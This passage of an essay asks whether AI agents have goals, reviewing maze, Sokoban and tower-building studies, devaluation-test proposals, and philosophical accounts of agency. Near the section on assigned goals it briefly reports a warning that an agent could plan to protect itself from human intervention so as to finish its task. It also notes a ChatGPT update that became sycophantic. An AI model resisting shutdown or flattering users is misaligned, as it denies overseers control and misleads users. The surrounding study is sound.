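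| What he wants | What is missing | What would help | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| His son at nursery school | They are too far away | His car | It needs a new battery |
| A new battery in the car | He has no battery | A repair shop | The shop doesn't know he needs one |
| The shop to know | He hasn't told them | A telephone | Nothing, if the telephone works |

He therefore begins with a phone call, although this brings his son no nearer to the school. A simpler method, *hill climbing*, picks whichever action makes the current state more like the goal, so it would give him no reason to make the call. James's iron filings behave similarly when they press against the card.

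People set subgoals too, as Anderson shows with the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. One person reasoned aloud that disk 4 had to go to peg 3. Disk 3 was in the way and had to go to peg 2, but disk 1 was in the way there, so the person moved disk 1 to peg 3. An observer who saw only this move would see the person put a disk on the peg they needed to clear for disk 4. Anderson and Kushmerick found that people took longer to make a move when they had to set more subgoals before it. This suggests that subgoals are part of how people solve the puzzle, not just a convenient way to describe their moves.

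Means-ends analysis also resolves an old objection to the psychologist Edward Tolman's theory that rats learn their way round a maze and use this knowledge when they have a goal. Edwin Guthrie complained that this left the rat "buried in thought", because Tolman hadn't explained how knowledge leads to movement. Anderson points out that a problem-solving method explains this, because it determines which action follows from a given goal and set of operators.

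Because the program stores its goal and its operators separately, a programmer can change one without the other, for example by changing the destination from the nursery school to the grandmother's house, or by adding taxis to the list of operators. But separate storage doesn't guarantee that the program will drop a means that has become unnecessary. Suppose a neighbour takes the boy to school while his father is on the phone. A program that checked only its current subgoal would still order the battery. To stop in time, it also has to check the higher goals that the subgoal serves.

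### Plans inside a trained network

A program that learns from rewards doesn't need a description of its goal. It learns a policy, which can be as simple as a table with entries like "in square 12 of the maze, go left". The rewards shaped the table during training, but nothing in it describes the exit. If someone moves the exit, the program still goes to the old place, much as the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. Most learned policies are now neural networks, which contain thousands or billions of numbers, so nobody can tell whether a network contains a goal or a plan just by looking at its numbers.

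Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so thinking ahead helps. The network had no separate model of the game. It was known to play better when given extra computing time before a move. Planning could explain this, but so might a collection of learned rules of thumb.

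Bush and colleagues counted the network as a planner only if it formed sequences of possible actions and evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and if those sequences influenced what it did. To find the sequences, they trained *probes*, small separate programs that predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction.

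Each of these probes had only 160 adjustable numbers and used only the network's activity for a single square. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the picture of the board instead of the network's activity, which makes it less likely that they had learned to solve the puzzle themselves.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing. The paths changed as the network computed. In one game, a longer path to a target replaced a short one because the short one was impossible. In another, the path from a box switched to a different target. Paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often in several parts of the board at once.

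A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans affected what the agent did. They changed the network's activity so that it represented a different plan, and could steer the agent into carrying that plan out. The plans also appeared during training at about the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra computing time. Together, these results are good evidence that the network plans, although nobody programmed it to.

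These results are weaker evidence that the agent stores a goal apart from its plans. The probes decoded where the agent would go and which way it would push the boxes, which are both means of reaching a goal. The network receives the positions of the targets as input, and the rule that boxes belong on them may be built into how it searches for paths rather than stored separately. To find a separate goal, researchers would have to find something in the network that they could change to redirect the same planning to another purpose, such as keeping the boxes off the targets.

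### A key without a door

A language-model agent receives its goal in words, so a user can change the goal without retraining the model. But the agent's behaviour may depend on more than those words. Arghal and colleagues examined this in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. They gave it a maze drawn in text, with one symbol for each square, and told it to reach a target. The model reasoned in words before each move up, down, left or right.

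Arghal and colleagues began by testing the agent in 300 random mazes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to full of walls. An algorithm worked out the best moves from every square for comparison. The agent chose one of the best moves about 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest, and it did worst in the mazes with the most walls. The researchers then mirrored and rotated the mazes, or swapped the start with the target. None of these changes made a reliable difference. An agent that had only learned to go right, as the one in CoinRun may have, would have failed in a mirrored maze.

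The mazes with a key are more directly relevant to goals and means. The agent needs the key only if a locked door blocks its way. Arghal and colleagues ran the agent 100 times with the door and 100 times without it.

| | Locked door | No door |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 100% | 98.9% |
| Moves that were among the best available | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Picked up the key | 100% | 17% |
| Other moves that went toward the key | Not applicable | 75% |

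The agent treated the key mostly as a means, but the key still attracted it a little when there was no door. Although 75% of its mistakes were moves toward the key, fewer than 3 moves in 100 were mistakes, so only about 2 in 100 were mistakes in that direction. Many mistakes would also go toward the key by chance, because from a square in a different row and column from the key, two of the four possible directions lead nearer to it.

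A further test gave the agent two routes of equal length, one of which had a useless key on it. An agent with no interest in keys should have no preference between the routes, unless it favors one for another reason, such as a habit of going up before going right. To control for this, Arghal and colleagues paired each run with one in the same maze without the key.

With the key present, the agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs and reached the target in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% without the key. Arghal and colleagues concluded that the key had biased the agent's choice of route and slightly lowered its success. The bias seems real, since an agent with no preference would be expected to pick up the key in about 50% of runs. But the difference in success is about four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

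The control is also less informative than it could be. Arghal and colleagues compared how much the paths in each pair of runs overlapped, found a similarity of 65.6%, and attributed the difference to the key. But the model chooses its words partly at random, so two runs in the same maze would differ anyway. It would be more useful to know how often the agent took the same route when there was no key on it.

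Arghal and colleagues suspect that the attraction to keys comes from the model's training text, in which keys usually mean progress in a game. The instructions may have contributed, because they explained the symbols for keys and doors. In the maze with two routes, picking up the key took no extra moves, so even an agent whose only goal was to reach the target might reasonably have taken it in case it proved useful. The maze without a door is therefore the better test of whether the agent treats a key as a goal, since a detour to the key wastes moves there.

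### Decoding the agent's map and plans

An agent that takes a wrong turn in a maze may have a different goal, or it may be pursuing the target with a poor idea of where things are. To distinguish these possibilities, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason.

The best probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly. They usually found the agent and the target but also marked neighbouring squares as containing them, and they often missed walls. Even in the largest mazes, the position they gave as most likely for the agent or the target was on average less than two steps from the true one. The model seems to have something like a blurred map, with the agent and the target in roughly the right places.

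Arghal and colleagues then calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. They took this to suggest that many mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the target.

However, the decoded map often predicted the agent's moves less well than the real maze did. In the smallest mazes, 97.3% of the agent's moves were right for the real maze, but only 90.1% were right for the map. If the map accurately recorded what guides the agent, it should predict the moves better than the real maze does. Arghal and colleagues attribute the result to their method, which forced each map to have one position for the agent and one for the target. When they allowed several likely positions, the maps explained more moves than the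 real maze did. But a map that allows more positions is likely to fit more moves whether or not it is accurate, which may account for part of the improvement.

They also tried to decode plans. A decoder had to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once from the model's activity at a single moment. A decoder that predicted them one by one could have continued its own earlier guesses, for example by following "right, right" with another "right", even if the model had no plan that far ahead.

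After the model had reasoned, the best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for random guessing. Activity from before reasoning was more useful for predicting longer sequences. With it, the decoder predicted the first five moves without a mistake in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The accuracy of the probes' maps also fell after reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the maze and the longer route toward the next move.

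This is much weaker evidence of long plans than Bush and colleagues found in Sokoban. Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, because an agent crossing open ground often makes the same move several times in a row. A larger decoder didn't do consistently better than a smaller one. That counts against the decoder having solved the maze by itself, but it doesn't show that the model acts on a plan.

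Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's behaviour by replacing parts of its activity with activity from a maze where the agent or target was somewhere else. This worked only when they replaced the activity in all the model's layers at once, either at the symbols of the maze or just before the chosen move. Replacing everything the model has computed about the maze is close to showing it a different maze, so the result doesn't establish that the agent uses the map the probes decoded to choose its moves.

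All these results come from one small model in simple mazes that it could see completely. Arghal and colleagues chose fully visible mazes partly because language models, including the leading ones they tried, often retraced their steps when they could see only part of a maze. A stronger model might ignore useless keys or have a sharper map that is easier to connect to its moves.

### Ability and effort

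An agent may also fail to reach a goal because it doesn't use abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, distinguished this from a lack of ability. They asked eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to build towers from simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contained random error, so a careful builder would measure each block several times and average the results.

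To find out what each model was capable of, Everitt and colleagues gave it the parts of the job separately. For the tower, they asked it to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how high a tower the model would build if it measured just as carefully during the whole task. Their score for goal-directedness is

(*E*[*R*] − *E*[*R*<sub>random</sub>]) / (*E*[*R*<sub>able</sub>] − *E*[*R*<sub>random</sub>])

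where *R* is the result the model achieved, *R*<sub>random</sub> is the result of acting at random, *R*<sub>able</sub> is the result it could achieve by making full use of its abilities, and *E* is the average. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model could average 17 centimetres but builds towers of 16.5, its score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

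Every model took fewer measurements when finding a block's height was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and continued without measuring again, although its output included a note that it probably should. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

Poor results didn't always lead to a low score. In another task, the models had to build two towers of nearly equal height while the program changed 20% of their actions at random and sometimes inserted irrelevant text. None did this perfectly, but the same two models scored very high because they built about as well as they had in the separate building test. GPT-4o was excellent at building when that was its only task, but no better than the others in the full task, so its score was lower.

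Everitt and colleagues treat the score as a measure of how willing a model is to use its abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly general trait of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" also improved its towers, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

"Willingness" may still be too strong a word. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so taking few measurements may serve another goal or just be a trained tendency. Remembering to be careful during a larger job is arguably an ability of its own, which the separate tests don't measure. Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always understood how to approach the tasks, but on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. The scores date from March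 and April 2025, so they are more useful for understanding the method than for judging current models.

In these experiments, users told the models what to achieve. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models would also work for outcomes they had chosen themselves. They tested seven models, including several newer than those Everitt and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Each model chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Its choices were consistent enough for Zhou and Ackerman to rank the outcomes and use the ranking to predict, on average, 94% of its other choices.

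They next asked the models to write essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese into English. The instructions described a competition and said that if the model's work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked highly in one version and low in the other. Three other language models, which were not told what the sponsor had promised, judged which piece of work was better.

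| What differed between the two versions | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome or a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well or none | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The promise of a preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the work of any of the seven models in any of the four tasks. The models could have done better work, since encouragement improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The judges could also recognise better work. Zhou and Ackerman's results are consistent with a small effect, with a plausible upper limit of 53.6%, but not with one anywhere near as large as the effect of encouragement.

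A model's choice between two outcomes is therefore poor evidence that it will act to bring about the one it chose. Rats usually do act to get the outcome they prefer, as the devaluation experiments showed. Harmful outcomes made the models' work worse, so the models didn't ignore consequences altogether, as they might have if they had treated the sponsor as a fiction. But Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and this training may have affected the writing without the models trying to prevent anything.

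### A devaluation test for trained agents

None of these experiments is quite the devaluation test that rats have passed. Schulz and Scheuber have proposed such a test for trained agents, though they haven't yet run it. It has three steps:

1. Reward an agent for giving certain responses to certain cues. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy at length.
2. Make one of the outcomes worthless. The experimenter can either set its reward to zero in a separate phase, without comment, or tell the agent that the outcome no longer counts.
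3. Present the cues again without any feedback, so that the agent can't learn during the test.

The proposal comes from psychiatry. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often kept responding for outcomes they knew had become worthless. Schulz and Scheuber worked out what to expect from an agent that keeps responding in this way if the cause is weak goal-directed control, and what to expect if the cause is excessive habit.

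| | Weak goal-directed control | Excessive habit |
|---|---|---|
| Brief or long training | It keeps responding after either | It keeps responding only after long training |
| Does it know which response earns which outcome? | Poorly | Yes |
| Researchers silence the pathway from cue to response | It keeps responding | It stops |

Testing only whether the agent stops would leave several explanations open, as it does with rats. A language model's behaviour could also have what Schulz and Scheuber call the *extrapolation explanation*, which doesn't apply to rats. The model's training text includes descriptions of how habits form and of what people do when a reward loses its value, and it may describe the experiment itself. The model may therefore stop or carry on because that is what the text would lead one to expect, without having anything like a goal or a habit.

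Schulz and Scheuber illustrate it with an experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues on GPT-4. The model scored as highly anxious on a questionnaire after reading stories of traumatic events, and as less anxious if it then read a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber gave the same texts to three models from other developers and asked how a person who had read them would score. All three predicted the rise and fall in the anxiety score, and roughly how large each would be. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4 had some state resembling anxiety, because a model that merely continued the text in the expected way would have given similar answers. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies of machines, and none of those that used a machine trained on text had tested whether extrapolation could explain the results.

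When an agent has been trained with rewards for weeks, another model can't make such a forecast because there is no short text to show it. The researchers instead propose a *told copy*, which is the agent as it was before training, with a description of the training in its instructions. Suppose the trained agent keeps responding for a worthless outcome. If the told copy does the same, the description alone is enough to produce the behaviour, and the experiment hasn't shown that the training created a habit. If the told copy stops, the training probably had an effect beyond that of the description. The researchers must first check that the copy can use such descriptions, because a small model may fail to follow them.

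The same explanation can be applied to the maze agents. Text about games could well explain why a useless key attracted GPT-OSS-20B, as Arghal and colleagues suggested. It less easily explains how the agent found its way through hundreds of random mazes, since no text describes the solution to each one. A model trained on text about games may have learned both what players usually pick up and how to plan a route. The encouragement in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment is harder to interpret, because people in stories and manuals do better work when told how much it matters.

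Schulz and Scheuber consider silencing the pathway from cue to response the most informative part of their proposed test. The agent receives the same input before and after, so the input can't explain a change in its behaviour. But researchers first have to find a pathway for habits that they can separate from the rest of the network, and a language model may not have one. Arghal and colleagues couldn't change their agent's moves by altering single layers. The Sokoban network may be a better place to start, because researchers have already found and altered its plans, and its training included no text about how planners behave.

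## Are artificial planners intentional agents?

A language-model agent can fetch a key because a locked door is in its way. Tomasello requires more of an *intentional agent*, which must have a goal, perceive the results of what it does, and choose among possible actions before it acts. His more complex types of agent also monitor their own decisions and share goals with others.

In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello recommended that researchers who want more human-like AI study how biological agents evolved. He argued that successive ancestors of humans had increasingly complex architectures for controlling action, each different in kind from the last. Humans then formed shared agencies, which they coordinate through language. If he is right that the architectures differ in kind, more speed or better sensors won't turn a goal-directed agent into an intentional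 one.

Language comes last in this series, as a way to coordinate creatures that already pursue goals. Developers of language models nearly reverse this order, training a model on text first and giving it tasks and tools later. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this can work because human text often reflects how people carry out tasks, so a model that predicts text well acquires some of their competence. Developers then connect the model to a *runtime*, software that passes text to the model and carries out the commands in its output. The runtime turns a prediction into an action when, for example, the model predicts what a clerk would type into a booking form and the runtime types it.

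The candidate for agency is therefore the model together with its runtime. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such systems, defines an agent by five operations: perceiving, tracking the state of things, deciding, acting and adapting to feedback. A model that answers one question and stops doesn't qualify, and neither does a script that runs the same steps whatever happens.

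In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton give the example of an agent that a user asks for a cinema ticket on a particular evening. The agent looks up screenings and reviews, considers which films the user has liked before, and buys a ticket. The table compares this kind of agent with two simpler machines.

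| Condition | Thermostat | Chess program | Language-model agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | The setting on its dial | A won game | The task in its instructions |
| Perception of results | One temperature | The exact position after each move | Whatever its tools return |
| Choice among possible actions | None | Compares moves before playing one | Can compare options, but the comparison may not control the action |
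| Monitoring of its own decisions | None | Slight, in how long it searches | Can check its own work, with uncertain effect |
| Goals shared with others | None | None | Coordinates with people, without good evidence of a shared goal |

### Keeping a goal and noticing results

A thermostat's setting is a goal only in the thin sense that it is a state set inside the device. A chess program has a rule for identifying a won game, and that rule is separate from the moves the program considers. If a programmer reversed the rule, the same search would look for ways to lose.

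The ticket agent receives its goal as a sentence. The 2026 survey treats the goal as a condition of each run rather than as part of the agent. But the runtime can include that sentence in the model's input at every step, which puts the goal inside the system as a whole, much as the setting is inside the thermostat.

Whether the sentence works as a goal depends on what the agent does when a plan fails. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses the term *goal persistence* for changing strategy to pursue a goal past obstacles. This is James's fixed end with varying means. If one cinema has sold out, a persistent agent looks for the same film elsewhere. The paper separates this trait from *independent operation*. An agent that asked its user for advice at every obstacle would be less independent but could be just as persistent. A third trait, *preference rigidity*, includes favouring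 one method whatever the task requires. A very rigid agent would treat its method a little as Nora treated her scissors.

Tomasello's contrast between flexible living agents and present machines fits the chess program, which receives the position of every piece. It fits the ticket agent less well. While looking for a seat, the agent may find that members pay half price on Thursdays and suggest another evening, although nobody told it to look for discounts.

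The contrast still holds better for machines with bodies than for software agents. Chai and Railton report that robots and autonomous vehicles have trouble with perception and action and remain largely in research and early deployment. Agents that act only through software, such as coding agents, are among the most commercially mature.

### Choosing an action and checking the choice

The chess program meets the condition of choice most clearly. It works through possible moves and replies, and may refuse a free knight because taking it would lose the game several moves later. Tomasello's lizard lacks this restraint. But the rules of chess supply the program's options, whereas a squirrel has to think of going round the glass itself. The program also never considers doing anything other than playing chess.

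The ticket agent has to come up with its options as well as compare them. A model can write out several lines of reasoning before it acts, which Chai and Railton say significantly improves its performance. Yet the written comparison may not determine the choice. The model might have picked the nearest cinema anyway, and written a comparison because good answers usually contain one. An experimenter could test this by editing the comparison to favour another cinema and checking whether the agent buys a different ticket. In a similar test, researchers altered the plans inside the Sokoban network, and its moves changed. The evidence for language models is weaker, and Chai and Railton describe the models' ability to reason about hypothetical cases as "relatively shallow".

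An undated essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, argues that simply combining modules for perception, planning and action isn't enough to produce robust goal-directed behaviour. It gives the example that people couldn't yet trust a language-model agent to submit a grant proposal through a government website. Chai and Railton's account of agents already working in software engineering and research suggests that this example is out of date. In any case, an agent that fails to submit a form may still have been trying to submit it, just as a person who can't open a box because the lid is stuck still wants to open it.

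An intention also requires commitment to the chosen plan. *The Cartesian Cut* argues that language-model agents differ from brains in where this kind of control is located. In a brain, prediction is part of layered feedback control calibrated by the consequences of action. In a language-model agent, the runtime holds much of the control, for example in a stored list of steps. An engineer could change the list halfway through a task, and the model might well carry out the altered plan without flagging the change. People rely on lists too, but someone who finds an item on her list that doesn't fit her plans will usually wonder who wrote it.

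Tomasello's *rational agents*, such as chimpanzees, also monitor their own decision-making. Some chess programs do this in a very simple way by searching longer when their preferred move keeps changing. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes language-model frameworks that divide a goal into parts, use tools and evaluate their own work, and calls this "thinking about their own thinking". The phrase overstates what they do if the evaluation doesn't affect the agent's actions, as with Gemini 1.5 Pro's note about measuring a block again.

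The double-checking test that some great apes passed would be easy to adapt. Suppose the ticket agent picks a cinema from a listings page and then finds a hint that the page is out of date. If it goes back to check before it pays, it may be questioning the basis of its decision. The experimenter would first have to remove any instruction to check before every payment, because an agent following that instruction would check even if it had no doubts.

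Chai and Railton cite the control theory principle that an effective regulator needs a model of the process it regulates. An agent that regulates its own decisions would therefore need a model of how it makes them. They think neural networks can in principle acquire such self-models, but this doesn't imply that the ticket agent has one.

Even if it does, the ticket agent fits awkwardly into Tomasello's series, in which each type has the abilities of those before it. It may be able to reconsider a decision, but it would be helpless if it had to catch an insect. Chai and Railton instead describe each agent by seven capacities that can vary separately:

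1. representing its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it;
2. having goals and directing its resources at them;
3. expecting some actions to be worth more than others;
4. deciding between actions;
5. planning sequences of actions and monitoring itself;
6. learning when results differ from expectations;
7. doing all this without outside control.

A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts when it detects dust scores low on this scheme. So does a sponge larva, which swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. The scheme describes machines better than a ladder does, but it predicts less. If Tomasello's ladder applied to machines, any machine that could reconsider its decisions should also be able to pursue a moving target, but a machine's profile on this scheme doesn't let us infer one ability from the other.

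### Goals that people assign

The people who use AI agents mostly decide what the agents are for. A passenger gives a self-driving car its destination, and the car works out the route. One might conclude that the car has no goals:

1. An agent has a goal only if it set the goal itself.
2. People set the final goals of artificial agents.
3. Artificial agents therefore have no final goals of their own.

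Chai and Railton accept the second premise for now, qualified by the word "mostly". The first premise is too strong because it would rule out people's desire for food, which natural selection gave them. A taxi driver also gets her destination from a passenger, but she finds a way around a closed road to reach it.

The comparison with evolution is limited, because evolution made people want food and company but didn't give anyone the goal of seeing a particular film on Friday. Chai and Railton point out that natural agents form and modify their final goals as well as their plans. The taxi driver accepts the destination because she wants the fare, and she can refuse the trip. A language-model agent may refuse a harmful task because of its training, but it has much less freedom to choose its final goals. The objection therefore identifies a real difference in autonomy, but it doesn't show that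 the agent fails to separate the goal it was given from the means of reaching it.

An assigned goal can also lead to goals that nobody assigned. Chai and Railton warn that an agent may form a plan to protect itself from human intervention, because it can't finish its task if someone turns it off. Staying on is then an instrumental goal that the user may not know about.

### Goals that belong to a character

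A language model can write a convincing speech for a burglar without wanting to steal anything, and the ticket agent may be doing something similar. Its developers trained it to produce what a helpful assistant would produce. On this view, the assistant is a character, and any desire to get the ticket belongs to the character rather than the model.

Chai and Railton write that chatbots lack a unified self and only simulate personality traits such as supportiveness, though they don't extend this view to an agent's goals. These traits can change abruptly. In one case they describe, a change intended to make ChatGPT more agreeable made its answers sycophantic and less useful, and OpenAI withdrew the release.

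The argument that a model is only playing a character is strongest when the model only produces text, because the character's actions then happen only in the story. An agent that buys tickets spends real money, just as an actor who takes the audience's silver has stolen it, whatever part he was playing. If a payment fails, the agent may try another way to pay, and if all goes well it stops once it has the ticket. Something in the system controls its actions by whether they lead to a ticket.

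The actor also has goals apart from his role, such as earning his wages, and it is unclear whether a model has any. Training rewarded the model for predicting text accurately, but a reward in training isn't enough to establish a goal, since the CoinRun agent didn't pursue the coin that had earned it rewards. If the model has no goals apart from the character's, it seems best to ascribe the goal of getting the ticket to the whole system while it plays that character.

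Such a goal may be fragile. If the instructions describe the assistant as a clerk who always loses the paperwork, a model that can easily book tickets might fail to book one because failing suits the character. The usual instructions describe a competent assistant, who would book the ticket, so an observer can't tell whether the goal or the character controls what the agent does. To find out, an experimenter would have to give the agent a character that conflicts with the goal.

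### A body with needs

*The Embodied Hijack* points out that, throughout evolution, anyone a human could talk to could also be hungry, hurt or killed. AI systems can hold a conversation without any of these vulnerabilities. They don't maintain themselves, and their operation isn't organised around staying in existence. One could build an argument against artificial goals on this difference:

1. Nothing can have a goal unless something matters to it.
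2. Things matter only to a being that has to keep itself alive.
3. Present AI systems don't have to keep themselves alive.
4. They therefore have no goals.

The third premise is hard to deny, but the second rests on a confusion between why goals evolved and what they are. Solving a crossword does nothing for a person's survival, and a parent who runs into a burning house for a child risks her own life. A machine's goal doesn't seem to come from self-maintenance either. A robot vacuum that returns to its charger maintains itself in a small way. If someone plugged it into the wall instead, it would no longer need to recharge, but it would clean the floor as before.

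The first premise is more plausible, since Tomasello himself describes a goal as something an organism is *motivated* to bring about. A rat's hunger affects how hard it works for a pellet. Zhou and Ackerman's language models didn't do better work for outcomes they had ranked highly, which is evidence against their having motives of their own. It is weaker evidence against their having goals in the thinner sense, because encouragement did improve their work.

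The objection is also a useful warning about observers. *The Embodied Hijack* argues that fluent conversation distorts how people interpret these systems, because human minds evolved to expect a living body behind the words. Older technologies imitated only single signs of life, such as movement or a voice. An agent saying that it wants to help is therefore much weaker evidence of a goal than what it does when someone removes the door from a maze.

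This argument may appeal largely because hunger and pain are conscious experiences, but agency and consciousness are separate questions. Tomasello does not mention experience in any of his conditions. Chai and Railton distinguish *phenomenal consciousness*, the felt quality of pains and colours, from *access consciousness*, the ability to represent one's own mental states and use them to guide thought and action. They see little reason to think that present AI agents have phenomenal consciousness, though they add that very little is understood about it. They think an agent's model of itself could be the beginning of access consciousness, which resembles the monitoring that Tomasello ascribes to apes. An agent might therefore meet all his conditions without feeling anything, just as a person who is daydreaming may feel a great deal without pursuing any goal.

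### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things, depending on the social situation, rather than a property of an individual. They therefore think it makes no sense to say that AI systems have more of it than before. In a study they cite, some people who talked with a chatbot came to regard it as an agent, while others didn't. They also suspect that companies benefit when the public thinks of AI products as agents, because blame can then fall on the product instead of its makers.

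People have to decide whom to hold responsible, and they can't do so just by knowing how a machine works. But disagreement among observers doesn't change how often the maze agent picks up a useless key. Even if ascribing goals is only a way of predicting behaviour, as one might conclude from Dennett's intentional stance, there must be some reason why it works for the ticket agent and not for a grain of sand. Calling a system an agent also doesn't free its makers from blame. Chai and Railton take AI agency seriously but still place responsibility in the near term with the producer or the user.

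*Interrogating artificial agency* argues that we have to consider both a system's architecture and its behaviour to judge whether it is an agent. A language model predicts the next piece of text, which has led critics to dismiss such models as "stochastic parrots", yet it can write computer code and answer exams. Neither text prediction nor these abilities settle whether it has goals, because a system might predict text by planning, or answer an exam without pursuing any goal.

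Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that large models are primarily a technology rather than agents, and that people use them, as they use libraries, to access information that others have accumulated. This describes a model on its own well, but a system built around a model may still be an agent. A person who looks up a train timetable in a library has a goal, although the library doesn't. In the same way, a program that calls a model a hundred times to get one ticket may be part of a system with a goal.

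### Working with a person

Chai and Railton describe an assistant built into smart glasses. It perceives the wearer's surroundings, tells her what to do next and adapts its instructions to what she does. If she is repairing a bicycle, she does the work with her hands and the assistant supplies the steps, so they have different roles, as Lena and Omar did with the box.

A joint goal requires more than roles that fit together. The assistant may have the goal that the bicycle gets repaired, but nothing in this description implies that it has the goal that *the two of them* repair it. If a neighbour takes over and finishes the job, the assistant has no reason to object, and the wearer has no reason to consult the assistant first. She is using it as a tool, even though it responds to her.

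Chai and Railton hope that AI agents will become "genuine collaborators on joint tasks", able to think critically about what they are asked to do. They think this requires a shared understanding of situations and purposes. They are less clear about how a person and a machine would become *committed* to each other, so that each could reproach the other for abandoning the task.

Chai and Railton compare AI agents with companies, which the law holds to their obligations although they have no unified mind or moral emotions. They argue that AI agents could also follow norms and respond to penalties, such as losing resources or a good reputation. A person might then have a binding agreement with an AI agent, as she can with a railway company. But a contract doesn't give its parties a joint goal, since the passenger wants to get home and the railway wants her fare. At present, if the assistant stops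 halfway through the repair, its user has to complain to the company that sold it.

Strasser (2024) calls exchanges with language models *quasi-social* because people bring their social skills to them and the machine has features that make this more than a fiction, though the exchanges aren't properly social. That seems right for the bicycle repair. The assistant can answer a question or wait while the wearer looks for a spanner, which a printed manual can't do. But if the wearer puts the glasses away without a word, the assistant doesn't seem to have any grounds for complaint.

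Chai and Railton also cite research in which groups of AI agents learned to divide labour and manage common resources without pre-programmed norms. This is evidence of coordination, but, as with the chimpanzee hunts in the Taï Forest, each agent may be doing only what is best for itself.

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) studied such abilities more directly in *The SocialAI School*, using experiments inspired by Tomasello's work and set in simple grid worlds. Language models can act in these worlds, as can agents trained with rewards. One experiment examined whether an agent that had learned to use a pointing gesture could use it in new contexts. Another, modelled on research with children, examined what an agent that had learned one role in a task knew about its partner's role. A third examined the effect of *scaffolding*, in which a teacher gives less help and demands more as the learner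 improves.

In Tomasello's theory, pointing depends on shared attention to a goal. If two people are looking for a ball and one points at a cupboard, the other understands that the ball may be inside. An artificial agent might learn only that it earns a reward by going to whatever its partner points at. It could then pass a test in new contexts, which an agent that had only learned to go to one particular cupboard would fail, without understanding why its partner was pointing.

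The partners in these grid worlds are also scripted, which makes the experiments easy to repeat, but a partner that only follows a script doesn't share a goal with anyone. An agent could therefore learn both roles perfectly and still show only that it understands the means, as with infants who swap roles. Kovač and colleagues present their environments as a first step and don't claim that they are enough to produce a socially competent agent.

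The experiment with the toy rabbits, in which three-year-olds waited for a partner they didn't need, suggests a better test of commitment. A person and a language-model agent could work on a long form that either could finish alone. They would first agree to do it together in half the trials, and merely work on it at the same time in the rest. The person would then stop. If the agent waited for her or tried to bring her back only in the trials with an agreement, it would behave like the three-year-olds.

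Training on text about considerate colleagues could produce the same result, so the experimenters would also have to rule out the extrapolation explanation that Schulz and Scheuber described.
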